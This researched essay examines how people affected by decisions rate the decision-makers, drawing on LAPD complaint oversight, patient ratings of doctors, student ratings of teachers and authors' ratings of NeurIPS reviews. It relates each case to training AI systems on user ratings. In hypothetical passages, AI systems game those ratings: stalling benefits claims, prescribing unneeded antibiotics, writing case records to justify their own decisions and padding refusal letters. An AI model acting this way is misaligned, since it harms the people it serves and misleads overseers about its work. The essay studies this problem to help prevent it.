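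A patient who may need heart surgery benefits from a careful doctor, but a tax cheat would rather have a careless inspector. Drivers also benefit from careless traffic policing, because they can contest fines they don't deserve and keep quiet when they wrongly escape one. Otherwise, random mistakes would cancel out on average, since a driver wants to avoid a fine equally whether guilty or innocent. A police officer who sympathises with drivers therefore has little reason to be careful, while a hostile officer has more.

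This strange recommendation depends on a strong assumption. In the 2004 model, the supervisor sees whatever the official has found and can require an honest report, so hostile officials cannot hide evidence that favours a client. If they could, an agency might replace capitulation with wrongful denials. Recruitment may also go wrong, because an agency that cannot observe applicants' attitudes can end up with both the people it most wants and the people it least wants. Someone who wants to undermine the agency's aims also values the power to do so.

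### Los Angeles, 1998 to 2006

In the late 1990s it emerged that members of an LAPD anti-gang squad in the Rampart area had committed serious crimes, including the theft of three kilos of cocaine from an evidence room. Courts overturned more than 100 convictions. In 1998 the department began sending every complaint against an officer to its Internal Affairs Division. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998, and the department dismissed 60 officers that year, compared with an earlier average of 13 a year.

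Even a groundless complaint blocked an officer's promotion or transfer while the case was open, and investigations took an average of 8.8 months in 1999. This is harsher than the 2003 model, in which officials are penalized only for proven mistakes, and closer to training an AI on raw thumbs-down ratings. In a 1999 survey, 80% of officers feared punishment for an honest mistake. Many also believed that gang members were coordinating false complaints against effective officers.

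Officers could avoid complaints by avoiding suspects. Some began to drive past them, a habit known in the department as "drive and wave". An AI that decides benefits claims might similarly avoid bad ratings by repeatedly asking for another document instead of refusing anyone.

The pressure eased in November 2002, when the department, facing a huge backlog of complaints, let commanding officers dispose of those they considered minor or frivolous without discipline. The department upheld 3,256 complaints in the first half of 2002 but only 916 in the first half of 2006, although people still filed more than 5,000 a year. The change went well beyond frivolous cases. In the last quarters of 2006 to 2008, the department upheld only 8 of 821 complaints of unauthorised force.

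Prendergast (2021), in *Drive and Wave*, compared the number of arrests with the number of recorded crimes before and after each change in oversight. His comparison group was the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, which polices nearby areas with a similar population and did not change its oversight.

| | 1998 to 2002 | By 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| LAPD, arrests per crime | down 40% | back to the 1998 level |
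| LAPD, arrests per serious crime | down 29% | about half the fall recovered |
| LAPD, narcotics arrests | down 45% | fully recovered |
| Sheriff's Department, arrests per crime | within 4% of the 1998 level | within 4% of the 1998 level |

Arrests per crime fell at 17 of the 18 LAPD stations. The swing did not appear at the nine Sheriff's stations surrounded by LAPD territory, or in arrests that the FBI and the California Highway Patrol made inside the LAPD's area.

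The 40% figure is a raw comparison, and Prendergast's more careful estimates are smaller. He compared individual stations, adjusting for the year and type of crime, and found that LAPD arrests per serious crime averaged 25.7% lower in 1999–2002 relative to the Sheriff's Department. When he weighted each crime equally, so that rare crimes such as homicide counted for less, the fall was 12%.

Narcotics arrests are another check on the theory. Drug sales rarely have a victim who calls the police, so an officer who ignores one runs little risk of a complaint. Narcotics arrests fell more than other arrests, but not by a large margin, and the station-level data showed no strong pattern. Prendergast takes the small gap to mean that victims had little influence over officers for any crime. He may be right, but a large gap would also have fitted his theory, so the small gap is weak evidence for it.

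### Was it the complaints?

Prendergast gives several reasons to doubt that the Rampart scandal itself caused the fall in arrests, though a scandal may make people trust the police less and call them less often, and may lower officers' morale. The scandal broke in 1997 and 1998, but arrests fell sharply only in 2000, after officers had time to see what complaints were doing to careers. The unrest over the police beating of Rodney King earlier in the decade was much greater, yet a similar measure of arrests fell by 18% then and by 39% after 1998. His best evidence is that arrests rebounded after the 2002 change, which had a bureaucratic cause and got no publicity, so public anger cannot easily explain the rebound. Officers did know about the change, from an internal memo predicting that morale "should soar".

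However, a change of police chief may also have contributed to the rebound. *Policing Los Angeles Under a Consent Decree* (Stone, Foglesong and Cole, 2009) describes how William Bratton, who became chief in 2002, focused the department on cutting crime and held its captains accountable for results. Like a new complaints procedure, a new chief would affect the LAPD but not the Sheriff's Department. Prendergast does not cover Bratton's arrival in his discussion of alternative explanations. Bratton's arrival cannot explain the fall in arrests before 2002, but it makes the rebound weaker evidence that the complaints procedure affected arrests.

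Stone and colleagues also read the period very differently. They studied the LAPD under a federal consent decree, a court-supervised reform agreement that took effect in 2001, and found no objective sign of "de-policing" since 2002. NBC Los Angeles' *Study LAPD Capable of Improving* reported their finding that stops rose from 587,200 in 2002 to 875,204 in 2008. They conclude that strong oversight and active policing can go together. But their comparison starts in 2002, when arrests were near their lowest, so it cannot show whether officers had withdrawn earlier. The disagreement is over how strict oversight was after 2002. The decree added monitoring and paperwork, while the department upheld far fewer complaints. If officers feared complaints, both sets of figures fit Prendergast's account.

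### Were the lost arrests worth making?

Prendergast acknowledges that some of the missing arrests may have been bad ones. Officers who use excessive force can make more arrests, so a fall in arrests may partly reflect better behaviour. He also found that force per serious crime rose by 35% after oversight weakened. In terms of the benefits example, the department may have been removing wrongful denials along with correct ones.

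Evidence from Chicago makes this plausible. Ba, Rim and Rivera (2024), in *The Relationship between Officer Misconduct and Conviction-less Arrests*, compared officers working the same shifts, which the department's rotating calendar assigns more or less at random. Officers with many recent complaints were 12% more likely than those with none to make arrests that led to no charges, and 31% more likely to make arrests that ended in a "not guilty" verdict. They were no more likely to make arrests that ended in a guilty verdict. If they had drawn complaints simply by being more active, they should have made more of those arrests too.

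When a court ruling and a union newsletter drew attention to the public release of complaint records, arrests that didn't lead to convictions fell. The response was strongest among officers with few or no complaints and weakest among those with the most. Ba and colleagues also found tentative signs that the officers with the most complaints withdrew from policing after the newsletter. So pressure from complaints can reduce bad arrests, but it may have the least effect on the officers whose conduct is worst.

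In Los Angeles, the evidence suggests that police also stopped making many good arrests. Arrests for violent crimes fell about as much as others. The largest absolute drop was for homicide, from 1.08 arrests per killing in 1998 to 0.67 in 2002, and few people would call those arrests marginal. Stone and colleagues report that the share of arrests leading to felony charges rose after 2002. If the department had mainly stopped making bad arrests before then, resuming them should have lowered that share. But Bratton's management may also have improved the quality of arrests, so this evidence is not decisive.

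Between 1998 and 2002, homicides rose by 49% in the LAPD's area and by 17% in a group of neighbouring cities, but did not change in the Sheriff's area. Prendergast concludes that the withdrawal probably contributed to the rise in the LAPD's area, though he notes that homicides had been falling faster there beforehand. He draws no conclusion about crime as a whole.

### Complaints and police activity in other cities

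In *The limit of oversight in policing*, Shi (2009) studied Cincinnati after the April 2001 riot over the police shooting of an unarmed Black teenager. Arrests fell, most of all in areas with a larger share of Black residents, and Shi found that felony crime surged. The case resembles Los Angeles, but the riot changed public feeling as well as oversight, and Cincinnati had no quiet change like the one in Los Angeles in 2002 to separate the two effects.

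*The Effect of Police Oversight on Crime and Allegations of Misconduct* (Ba and Rivera, 2019) tried to separate better behavior from reduced effort among police officers in Chicago. After the police union sent officers memos warning them about complaints, at times when the public was paying little attention, serious complaints fell, while officers' effort and crime did not change. A later version in the doctoral thesis *Essays on the Economics of Policing and Crime* (2023) reached the same result using two court rulings that increased oversight. After a major scandal, by contrast, stops fell and crime rose. The memo and court-ruling results are probably the strongest evidence against treating Los Angeles as typical, because officers who expected more scrutiny behaved better without doing less.

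Studies of individual officers found similar results. Kyle Rozema and Max Schanzenbach, whose Chicago research appears in the Invisible Institute's *Academic work citing CPDP*, found that officers committed less misconduct after the department upheld an allegation against them, with no sign that they withdrew from policing. Mikdash (2023) found that internal investigations, even those that ended in suspension, reduced neither officers' effort nor their use of force. Timing may matter, however. *Strengthening Police Oversight (2022)* used the nearly random assignment of Chicago complaints to supervisors who differed in how many they investigated. Officers whose complaints went to stricter supervisors made more arrests before a scandal and fewer after it.

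When police officers pull back, it need not do much harm. Campbell (2025), in *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety*, found that Seattle officers cut the stops they initiated themselves by 24% during a federal investigation in 2011. Serious crime did not detectably increase, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 2–3%. Traffic and suspicious-activity stops made up over 90% of the reduction, so officers seem to have dropped the work that mattered least. However, the scrutiny in Seattle came from federal investigators, and suspects could not trigger a personal penalty for an officer simply by complaining.

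Officers do not always withdraw when oversight increases. Los Angeles investigated every complaint, and officers who might have done nothing wrong faced long career delays. It is reasonable to think this combination mattered, but no study has varied the two features separately.

### Hearing from the victims as well

Wrongful grants stay hidden in the 2003 model partly because only the client can complain. Prendergast notes there that crime victims could sometimes report an officer who failed to make an arrest, and he includes such complaints in his Los Angeles study. In that study, officers choose whether to engage a suspect and whether to use excessive force, while suspects complain about force and victims about inaction. He also no longer assumes perfect outcomes, since an encounter may get out of hand or an investigator may mistake proper conduct for abuse.

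In this model, an officer who intends to behave properly engages only if the expected penalty for ignoring the crime, plus the reward from a higher chance of an arrest, outweighs the effort and the expected penalty for an encounter that goes wrong. When suspects complain more, the effect depends on how much influence victims have. If they have enough, officers stop using excessive force but keep working, and if they have little, officers stop engaging. Body cameras can have either effect, because they make suspects' complaints more credible.

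Victims had little influence in Los Angeles. In the first quarter of 2005, the department upheld 71 complaints of neglect of duty, and only 9 concerned a failure to investigate properly. Only about a fifth of serious crimes lead to an arrest, so a victim can rarely tell whether an officer tried. Complaining also takes effort, and *Going the Extra Mile (2025)* finds that in Chicago this effort most deters people who are seeking police help as possible crime victims. Making complaints easier could therefore correct some of the imbalance, if it brings in more victims than suspects. The taxpayers who would fund a wrongful grant to Helen are in an even weaker position than these victims.

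Paying officers by the arrest would reward engagement, but it would also reward false arrests and the use of force. Arrests for serious crimes are also infrequent, at only five or six a year for an LAPD street officer. Prendergast suggests making it easier to open an investigation into neglect, or checking a random sample of unsolved cases to see whether officers followed up. Such checks raise $\rho_n$, the chance of discovering a mistake that nobody had a reason to report. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat also used random checks.

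## Doctors rated by the patients whose requests they deny

Medicine is a good place to see how people rate denials that protect them. Unlike most arrested suspects, a patient who is refused an antibiotic for a cold usually benefits, because the drug would not work and could have side effects. Millions of American patients rate their care each year, and the ratings affect what hospitals earn.

### How patient surveys came to affect hospital pay

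The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. In 2002, CMS began developing a national survey of hospital patients called the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (HCAHPS). CMS's *National Implementation of the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems* (2018) gives the survey's history. Hospitals started using it in October 2006, and CMS has published the results since March 2008.

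At first, hospitals received their full annual payment increase if they submitted data, whatever their scores. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 then tied payments to the scores, starting with patients discharged in October 2012. According to CMS's *The Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program*, Medicare now withholds 2% of participating hospitals' payments and returns the money based on performance, which is measured partly by the survey.

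About 3.1 million patients complete the HCAHPS survey each year. Most questions ask patients how often something happened rather than how satisfied they were. CMS's *Crosswalk of Updated HCAHPS Survey Questions* lists some that count towards payment, such as how often doctors treated the patient with courtesy and respect and nurses explained things in an understandable way. These are effectively procedural ratings. But patients also give the hospital an overall rating, and a patient angry about a refusal may remember staff as less courteous than they were.

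Individual doctors can have more at stake than the hospital. *Real-time Patient Experience Surveys Lead to Better Scores (2025)* notes that many emergency departments use a commercial patient survey when deciding pay and promotion.

### Adjusting for the mix of patients

Some patients are harder to please than others, so CMS adjusts each hospital's scores before publishing them. The current method appears in CMS's *Patient-mix Coefficients for October 2026* (2026). Statisticians first estimate from the national data how much each patient characteristic raises or lowers the chance of the most positive answer. They then correct the hospital's score:

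$$y' = y + \sum_i a_i\,(h_i - m_i)$$

Here $y$ is the hospital's score after a separate correction for whether patients answered by post, phone or web, $h_i$ is the hospital's average on characteristic $i$, $m_i$ is the national average, and $a_i$ is the adjustment that cancels the characteristic's effect. For example, patients who planned their stay rate doctors' communication higher, so $a_i$ for planned stays is −6.96 percentage points. Nationally, 20% of patients definitely planned their stay, so a hospital where 60% did would lose about 2.8 points.

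The other characteristics are education, self-rated physical and mental health, age, language, the type of care combined with sex, and how quickly the patient responded. None records whether staff refused a request.

CMS could in principle adjust hospitals' ratings for refusals. Suppose a refusal lowers the chance of a top rating by 20 percentage points, and hospitals refuse something to 10% of patients on average. A hospital that refuses 30% would get 4 points back, which would remove most of the reason to give in. But it would get those points whether its refusals were right or wrong. The 20-point estimate would also include any drop caused by curt explanations, so the adjustment would partly excuse those too. An AI developer who added a fixed bonus to the rating of every refusal would have the same problem as the benefits agency that penalised every grant, because wrong refusals would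 earn the bonus too.

### Which refusals lower a rating

In *Association of Clinician Denial of Patient Requests with Patient Satisfaction* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2017), Jerant, Fenton and colleagues measured the effect of refusals on patients' satisfaction with their doctor. They surveyed 1,141 adults about 1,319 visits to 56 family doctors at a university health centre in northern California. About two-thirds of the visits included at least one request, and the doctors granted 85% of requests. For each type of request, the researchers compared patients whose doctor refused with patients whose doctor agreed, adjusting for the patients' health, personality and worry about their health, among other things. They expressed satisfaction as a percentile.

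| Request refused | Difference in satisfaction (percentile points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New medication other than painkillers or antibiotics | −20.4 | −29.5 to −11.2 |
| Referral to a specialist | −19.8 | −30.8 to −8.7 |
| Pain medication | −10.7 | −19.7 to −1.8 |
| Laboratory test | −9.2 | −17.5 to −0.9 |
| Antibiotic, X-ray or scan, other test | no statistically significant difference | |

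A 20-point drop would move a doctor from the middle of the range to the 30th percentile for that visit. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect of refusing antibiotics, because patients asked for one in only 107 visits and doctors refused only some of those requests.

Nobody checked whether the refusals were correct. Some of those patients may have needed the specialist, in which case their low ratings were fair comments on the doctor's work rather than outcome-induced bias. The refusals also weren't randomly assigned, and some patients might have asked for a referral because they already disliked the doctor.

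Hospital patients show a similar pattern. *Occurrence of sensitive topics during ward round* found that, among patients whose rounds touched on such topics, doctors had disagreed with 16% of those with low satisfaction and 7% of the others. Patients who knew less about their own care were also less satisfied, so some of the disagreements may have resulted from poor explanation.

Saving time is another reason, besides ratings, for doctors to grant requests. In The Rheumatologist, the journal editor Joseph Ross commented on Jerant and colleagues' study and pointed out that explaining why a patient doesn't need something takes longer than ordering it.

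### Antibiotics for colds

Viruses cause most coughs and colds, and antibiotics do nothing against viruses. Kathryn Martinez and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic studied 8,437 video visits for respiratory infections, in which 85 doctors prescribed antibiotics about two-thirds of the time. According to Healthcare Dive, 91% of patients who got an antibiotic gave the top rating, compared with 86% of those who got another drug and 72% of those who got no drug. Some of the infections may have needed antibiotics, so the gap may reflect good care as well as doctors giving in to patients.

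Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating mistakes in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*. They included only adults with an upper respiratory infection or bronchitis and excluded anyone with another condition that might justify an antibiotic. Every antibiotic in their data was therefore wrongly granted, at least going by the diagnoses. Patients rated the doctor in the app immediately after the visit.

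| | Antibiotic | Other prescription | No prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated visits | 7,074 | 29,654 | 10,967 |
| Five stars | 97.7% | 95.6% | 92.4% |
| One star | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.4% |

Kambam and colleagues question whether such small differences in five-star ratings mean much, and the differences probably don't matter to a patient choosing a doctor. But one-star ratings were about 17 times as common without a prescription as with an antibiotic. The 23% of visits that ended with no prescription produced two-thirds of all one-star ratings, so a manager who investigated only the worst ratings would mostly be investigating doctors who had prescribed nothing.

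The gap could also matter in training, depending on how developers turn ratings into a reward. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of five stars were 2.56 times as high with an antibiotic as with no prescription. Suppose a model wrongly prescribes antibiotics to 10% of these patients and gives the rest no prescription. If the reward is the log-odds of a five-star rating, training at $\beta = 1$ raises wrongful prescriptions to 22%. If the reward is the probability of five stars, the gap is only about 0.05 and the rate rises only to 10.5%.

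The diagnoses are a weak point in the study. A doctor who wants to prescribe an antibiotic can record sinusitis, which sometimes justifies one, and the visit then drops out of the data. Kambam and colleagues acknowledge that they could not detect this. An AI that writes the case record as well as making the decision could also write the record to justify its decision.

In England, general practices that prescribe fewer antibiotics tend to get slightly lower patient satisfaction scores. MDDUS's *Patient satisfaction ratings linked to antibiotic prescribing* (2015) describes a study of 7,800 practices, in which 25% less antibiotic prescribing went with satisfaction scores 0.5–1% lower. Because practices' scores are so close together, that difference was enough to lower a practice by 3–6 places in a ranking of 100. A small bias in ratings can therefore matter a good deal when pay depends on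 rank.

Most patients with a cough may not mind being refused an antibiotic. In *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study in several countries, 95% of patients were satisfied with the consultation, and only those who had hoped for an antibiotic were less satisfied without one. Doctors and patients agreed on whether the patient was satisfied barely more often than chance would predict. Yet prescribing was much more strongly associated with doctors' perceptions of patients' views than with what patients actually hoped for. Some doctors may therefore be giving in to pressure that no patient is applying, and changing the survey would not fix that.

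### The pain questions

The original HCAHPS survey asked patients how often staff controlled their pain well and how often staff did "everything they could" to help with it. By 2016 the United States was in an epidemic of opioid addiction and overdose, and doctors' groups argued that these questions made it worse. PROP, a group campaigning for more cautious opioid prescribing, and its allies told CMS in their *Petition for Rulemaking* (2016) that the questions encouraged aggressive opioid use, and asked the agency to remove them.

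The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2016) asked for a smaller change. It accepted that the survey should ask about pain but wanted CMS to stop tying payment to the answers. CMS agreed in November 2016, although it said of the questions' alleged influence on prescribing that "there is no empirical evidence of such an effect" (CMS, 2016). CMS would still collect and publish the answers, as AHA had reported when CMS proposed the change.

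From January 2018, the survey included new questions about how often staff talked with patients about pain and its treatment. The U.S. Pain Foundation, a patients' group, had opposed replacing the old questions. Critics on the other side said even the new wording might push staff to prescribe. In October 2018 Congress passed the SUPPORT Act, a large law on the opioid crisis. HFMA's *HCAHPS Changes Coming in Opioid Bill* (2018) explains that from 2020 the law barred questions about communication on pain unless they took into account whether staff had told the patient about the risks of opioids and about alternatives. CMS (2018) then announced it would drop the pain questions, citing the law, a presidential commission and possible unintended consequences. The change applied to patients discharged from October 2019 onward.

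It remained unclear whether the questions had ever increased prescribing. Patients do seem to prefer getting painkillers, and the evidence for this first step of the argument is better. Besides the 10.7-point drop that Jerant and colleagues found, *Prescription Opioid Use and Satisfaction With Care Among Adults With Musculoskeletal Conditions* (Sites and colleagues, 2018) found that people who regularly used opioids had 32% higher odds of being highly satisfied with their care than people who did not. That study was also observational, and the opioid users may have been more satisfied because their doctors had treated their pain successfully.

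The second step is that hospitals or doctors prescribed more because of the survey. Many clinicians told CMS that they felt pressure to do so, which is evidence of their motives but not of how much they prescribed. HFMA also cites a 2017 study that found no correlation between hospitals' pain scores and opioid prescribing after surgery. This counts against the idea that prescribing more improved a hospital's score, but it is weaker evidence about whether the survey led doctors to prescribe more, since a doctor who wrongly believed that opioids raised scores would still have done so. Surgical patients may also be a poor test, because doctors are less likely to refuse painkillers to them than to someone with chronic back pain.

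The pain questions affected only about 0.06% of a hospital's payments in 2016, because 2% of payments depended on the hospital's performance score, the survey made up a quarter of that score, and pain was one of the survey's eight topics. Healthcare Dive puts the peak in opioid prescriptions at 2010, two years before scores began to affect payments, so the payments cannot have caused the earlier rise. They could have slowed the fall, though, and the published scores may have had some influence from 2008.

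Given all this, CMS's first decision, to remove the payment link, looks sensible because it did little harm and kept the information. Deleting the questions is harder to defend, because staff do sometimes leave patients in pain, and the survey no longer asked those patients about it. The exception in the SUPPORT Act suggested a better question, which would have separated patients whom staff had told about the risks from patients whom staff had refused without explanation.

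### Do satisfied patients get better care?

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 adults, with death records for about 36,000 of them. The most satisfied quarter spent about 9% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission. They were also 26% more likely to die during the follow-up period, which lasted several years for some people.

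The study found a correlation between patient satisfaction and mortality, but it did not record requests or refusals, so it does not show that doctors harmed patients by giving them whatever they asked for. People with serious illnesses may see the same doctor often and come to like them, or get more attention because they are ill. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for chronic disease and self-rated health, but such measures are crude. This objection isn't decisive, since the HCAHPS adjustments show that patients who say they are in poor health tend to give lower ratings. Illness would have to raise satisfaction in some way that self-rated health misses. Even so, a single measure of satisfaction, taken up to several years before a death, is weak evidence that pleasing patients raises their risk of death.

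Other studies point the opposite way. *Patient Satisfaction and Its Relationship With Clinical Quality and Inpatient Mortality in Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Glickman et al., 2010) covered 6,467 heart attack patients at 25 hospitals and found that hospitals with more satisfied patients followed treatment guidelines more closely and had fewer deaths. Stein and colleagues (2015) also found that patients' perceptions were associated with the quality of care across 4,605 hospitals. These are correlations as well, and they could arise because well-funded hospitals have both better food and better surgeons.

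Patient ratings can reflect differences in quality between hospitals and still be wrong about refusals. A hospital's average depends mostly on things patients can judge fairly well, such as whether a nurse came when they called. Refusals are a small share of patients' care, so the bias they cause hardly shows in the average. An AI developer who validated user ratings by checking that better models get better averages could miss the same problem, and would then use those ratings to train the model on individual decisions, including refusals.

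### Does a good explanation help?

Paterniti and colleagues (2010), in *Getting to "No"*, sent actors to doctors to ask for an antidepressant. In 88 of 199 visits, the doctor did not prescribe one. The actors were more satisfied when the doctor took up the patient's point of view, for example by asking what lay behind the request, than when the doctor just ordered tests or offered a sleeping pill. The actors had no illness and did not want the drug, so their ratings come close to measuring only how the doctor handled the request. They show that the doctor's manner matters, but not how much it would console a patient who did want the drug.

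*Parent Expectations for Antibiotics, Physician-Parent Communication, and Satisfaction* (Mangione-Smith et al., 2001) reports on parents who had a real stake in the doctor's decision. Among parents who expected an antibiotic for their child and did not get one, satisfaction averaged 76 out of 100 if the doctor said the child might get one later if they did not improve, and 59 if the doctor did not say this. The difference is large, but the doctors who said this were offering a possible antibiotic as well as an explanation.

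Written information and delayed prescriptions have had more mixed effects on patient satisfaction. With a delayed prescription, the patient gets the drug but is asked to wait before using it. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* found that delayed prescriptions lowered satisfaction in two British studies, significantly in only one of them, and made no significant difference in New Zealand or Spain. In the one trial of information booklets that measured satisfaction, patients who got the booklet were slightly less satisfied, but the difference could be due to chance. More generally, *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care* reports that patients who receive information and reassurance tend to be highly satisfied.

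The doctors in Kambam and colleagues' study had all taken a role-play course on explaining to patients why they did not need an antibiotic. Their antibiotic prescribing rates were almost 75% lower than published telemedicine rates for upper respiratory infections and 50% lower for bronchitis, yet 92% of patients who were prescribed nothing gave them five stars. The link between antibiotics and ratings was also weaker than in Martinez and colleagues' study. The training may explain these results, but the study had no untrained comparison group, and the two studies covered different years and illnesses.

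More time might also help. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) reports that in a study of children's telemedicine visits, longer visits went with better ratings only when the doctor did not prescribe an antibiotic. Paediatricians prescribed fewer antibiotics than other doctors and still had 50% higher odds of a five-star rating. Kambam and colleagues looked for the same pattern in adults but found that an extra minute helped about equally whatever the doctor prescribed.

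Doctors can also soften a refusal by prescribing something else. In Kambam and colleagues' data, 62% of patients got a drug such as a cough suppressant or a nasal spray, and they rated the visit better than patients who got nothing. Such drugs can relieve symptoms, so prescribing them may well be good care, but a system trained on these ratings would learn to prescribe them whether or not they helped.

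### When patients cannot see what a refusal spared them

Collecting the rating later, after the consequences, would help less here than in the earlier bank example. The bank customer eventually learns that the payee was a swindler, but a patient refused an antibiotic for a cold gets no similar evidence that the doctor was right. The cold clears up in a week or so with or without the drug, and patients who took it may credit it and ask for it again. A patient refused an opioid feels the pain but can't observe the addiction that did not happen.

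Patients' prior knowledge of medicine might make more of a difference. *Patient Expectations, Satisfaction and Perceptions of Specialization in Family Medicine (2026)* asked patients in Türkiye whether they would be pleased if their family doctor granted a request for antibiotics. Those who said no had higher health literacy, meaning they were better at finding and using medical information. The question was hypothetical, and people with higher health literacy may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that some patients would approve of the refusal if they understood it.

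Refusing an antibiotic also protects others, because each unnecessary course helps resistant bacteria spread. A patient who tolerates antibiotics well and worries about a small chance of a bacterial infection might understand all of this and still want the prescription.

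## Teachers rated by students and reviewers rated by authors

Student ratings of teachers are easier to check against results than patient ratings of doctors, because colleges keep better records. Students who rate a calculus teacher usually go on to courses that use calculus, and their marks there are some evidence of how well the teacher taught. Few patients who are refused an antibiotic find out whether it would have helped.

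### Ratings and later marks at the US Air Force Academy

Students normally choose their teachers, so a popular teacher may attract better students. The US Air Force Academy avoids this problem by assigning students at random to professors in its compulsory courses. Everyone taking a course follows the same syllabus and sits the same exams. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses the records of 10,534 students to estimate how each professor of introductory calculus affected students' marks in that course and in later compulsory courses that build on it, such as aeronautics.

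Students tended to give higher ratings to professors who raised their calculus marks more, and lower ratings to those who raised their later marks more. Professors' ranks for student-rated effectiveness had a correlation of 0.36 with their ranks for calculus marks and −0.31 with their ranks for later marks. The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings. More specific questions gave similar results. Professors who scored well for "amount you learned in the course" also tended to have students who did better in calculus and worse afterwards, though the link with later marks was statistically weaker for that question.

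Lenient grading cannot explain this. The calculus professors marked exams together, each grading one question for every student, and they set no quizzes of their own. But they saw the exam in advance, and Carrell and West suggest that some taught closely to it while others taught calculus more broadly. They also suggest that students who did badly in calculus may have worked harder later to make up for it. In either case, the students rated the result they could see at the time. A demanding course can resemble a denial that protects the person, because a student has to rate it now but might be glad of it two years later.

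The evidence for a negative correlation is weaker than the evidence against a positive one. The negative correlation was found only among calculus professors, and the underlying relationship between the two effects was not statistically significant. Carrell and West's 2008 working paper, which also covered chemistry and physics, described ratings across all subjects more mildly, as "poor predictors" of later achievement.

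### Wellesley College's cap on grades

Calculus professors at the Air Force Academy could not raise their ratings by giving better grades. A policy at Wellesley College shows how ratings change when grades fall for a reason unrelated to the teaching. From autumn 2004, the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students was not supposed to exceed a B+. Economics and most of the sciences already graded below that level, so the cap mainly affected the humanities and the other social sciences.

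*The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) compared the departments affected by the policy with the others, before and after the change. Grades in the affected departments fell by about a sixth of a letter grade relative to the others, and professors' ratings fell by 0.11 on a four-point scale. The share of students who chose "do not recommend" rose from about 5% to just over 7%.

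Nearly every student submitted a rating, because they had to do so to see their grades promptly. The fall in ratings is therefore unlikely to have come from a change in who responded. The requirement also suggests that students gave their ratings before seeing their final grades, and so were reacting to the grade they expected or to the policy itself. The ratings were anonymous, so Butcher and colleagues could not check whether the students who lost the most under the policy lowered their ratings the most. Enrolment in the capped courses also fell by nearly a fifth, so some of the unhappiest students may have avoided those courses and so not rated their professors.

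A 0.11-point fall would hardly worry a professor with excellent ratings, but the cap changed grades only slightly, and most students still got an A or a B. A paper's author can get a much worse result, such as rejection.

### Authors' ratings of reviews at NeurIPS 2022

At large AI conferences, several reviewers read each paper, write a review and recommend accepting or rejecting the paper. A more senior meta-reviewer then weighs the reviews. Reviewing is a fair match for the work of an AI that decides claims, because each review contains a verdict and the reasons for it. The raters are the authors, who are affected by the verdict. Conference organizers have long known that authors prefer reviews that recommend acceptance, but earlier surveys could not rule out that those reviews were better.

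Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested this at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. They recruited 7,740 volunteers, who between them rated 9,870 reviews:

- 3,429 authors rated the reviews of their own papers.
- 2,395 reviewers rated the other reviews of a paper they had reviewed.
- 493 meta-reviewers rated the reviews of a paper they had handled.
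- 1,423 outsiders, who had reviewed or handled other papers at the conference, rated the reviews of a paper in their field.

All of them gave each review an overall score on a seven-point scale. They also rated on a five-point scale whether the review showed an understanding of the paper, covered everything it should, supported its claims and gave constructive feedback. Authors clearly gave higher ratings to more favourable reviews, while ratings from the three groups with no paper at stake showed no strong trend with how favourable the review was.

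To measure the difference fairly, Goldberg and colleagues looked for papers on which the same author had rated one review recommending acceptance and another recommending rejection. The longer review could be at most one and a half times as long as the shorter. Each review also needed ratings from at least two people other than the paper's authors, and the averages of those ratings for the two reviews could differ by no more than a point. This left 418 pairs.

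| What authors rated | Average lead of the accepting review | Scale | Chance that the accepting review scored higher (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 1.41 | 7-point | 82% |
| Understanding of the paper | 1.12 | 5-point | 78% |
| Coverage | 0.97 | 5-point | 76% |
| Support for its claims | 1.28 | 5-point | 80% |
| Constructiveness | 1.15 | 5-point | 77% |

The authors had nothing to gain by giving low ratings to reviews that recommended rejection, because their ratings had no effect on the reviewers or on whether the conference accepted the paper. The bias might well be larger in a system where a bad rating could hurt the reviewer or overturn the decision.

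Outcome-induced bias is a simpler explanation for most of the 1.41-point gap than authors' better knowledge of their own papers. The matching doesn't exclude knowledge as a partial cause, since an author may notice that a rejecting reviewer misread a proof when an outsider would not. But reviewers also misread papers in the author's favour, for instance by praising a result that the paper does not contain, and an author using the same knowledge impartially would mark those reviews down too. For knowledge to explain a gap this large, rejecting reviews would have to contain far more misreadings than accepting ones, and the other reviewers and the meta-reviewers, who also knew the papers, would have to have missed most of them.

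### Detailed questions carry the same bias

In this study, asking authors whether a reviewer had understood the paper did not separate the quality of the reviewer's work from the verdict. Authors who disliked the verdict also thought that the reviewer had understood less and supported the criticisms poorly. Relative to the width of the scale, the gap for supporting claims (1.28 out of 4 points) was larger than the gap for overall quality (1.41 out of 6).

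The same may be true of procedural ratings, including those from benefit claimants. A developer who asks a refused user "Did the system understand your situation?" should expect the refusal to lower the rating. The ratings can still be useful for comparing one refusal with another, because a rejected author can think a careful rejection better than a careless one, but it is unsafe to use them to compare refusals with approvals.

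Raters with no stake in the result have other biases. In a separate randomised trial, Goldberg and colleagues padded ten reviews with repeated summaries, copied abstracts and other filler, raising the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding content. They showed either the original or the padded version to 458 people who had not handled the paper. The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. Meta-reviewers also rated the padded versions higher, though perhaps by a little less. These raters were judging the quality of a review and not whether its recommendation was right, so an independent check of a decision might be less sensitive to padding. But if an agency trained its AI on outsiders' ratings of its refusal letters, the AI could easily learn to write long ones.

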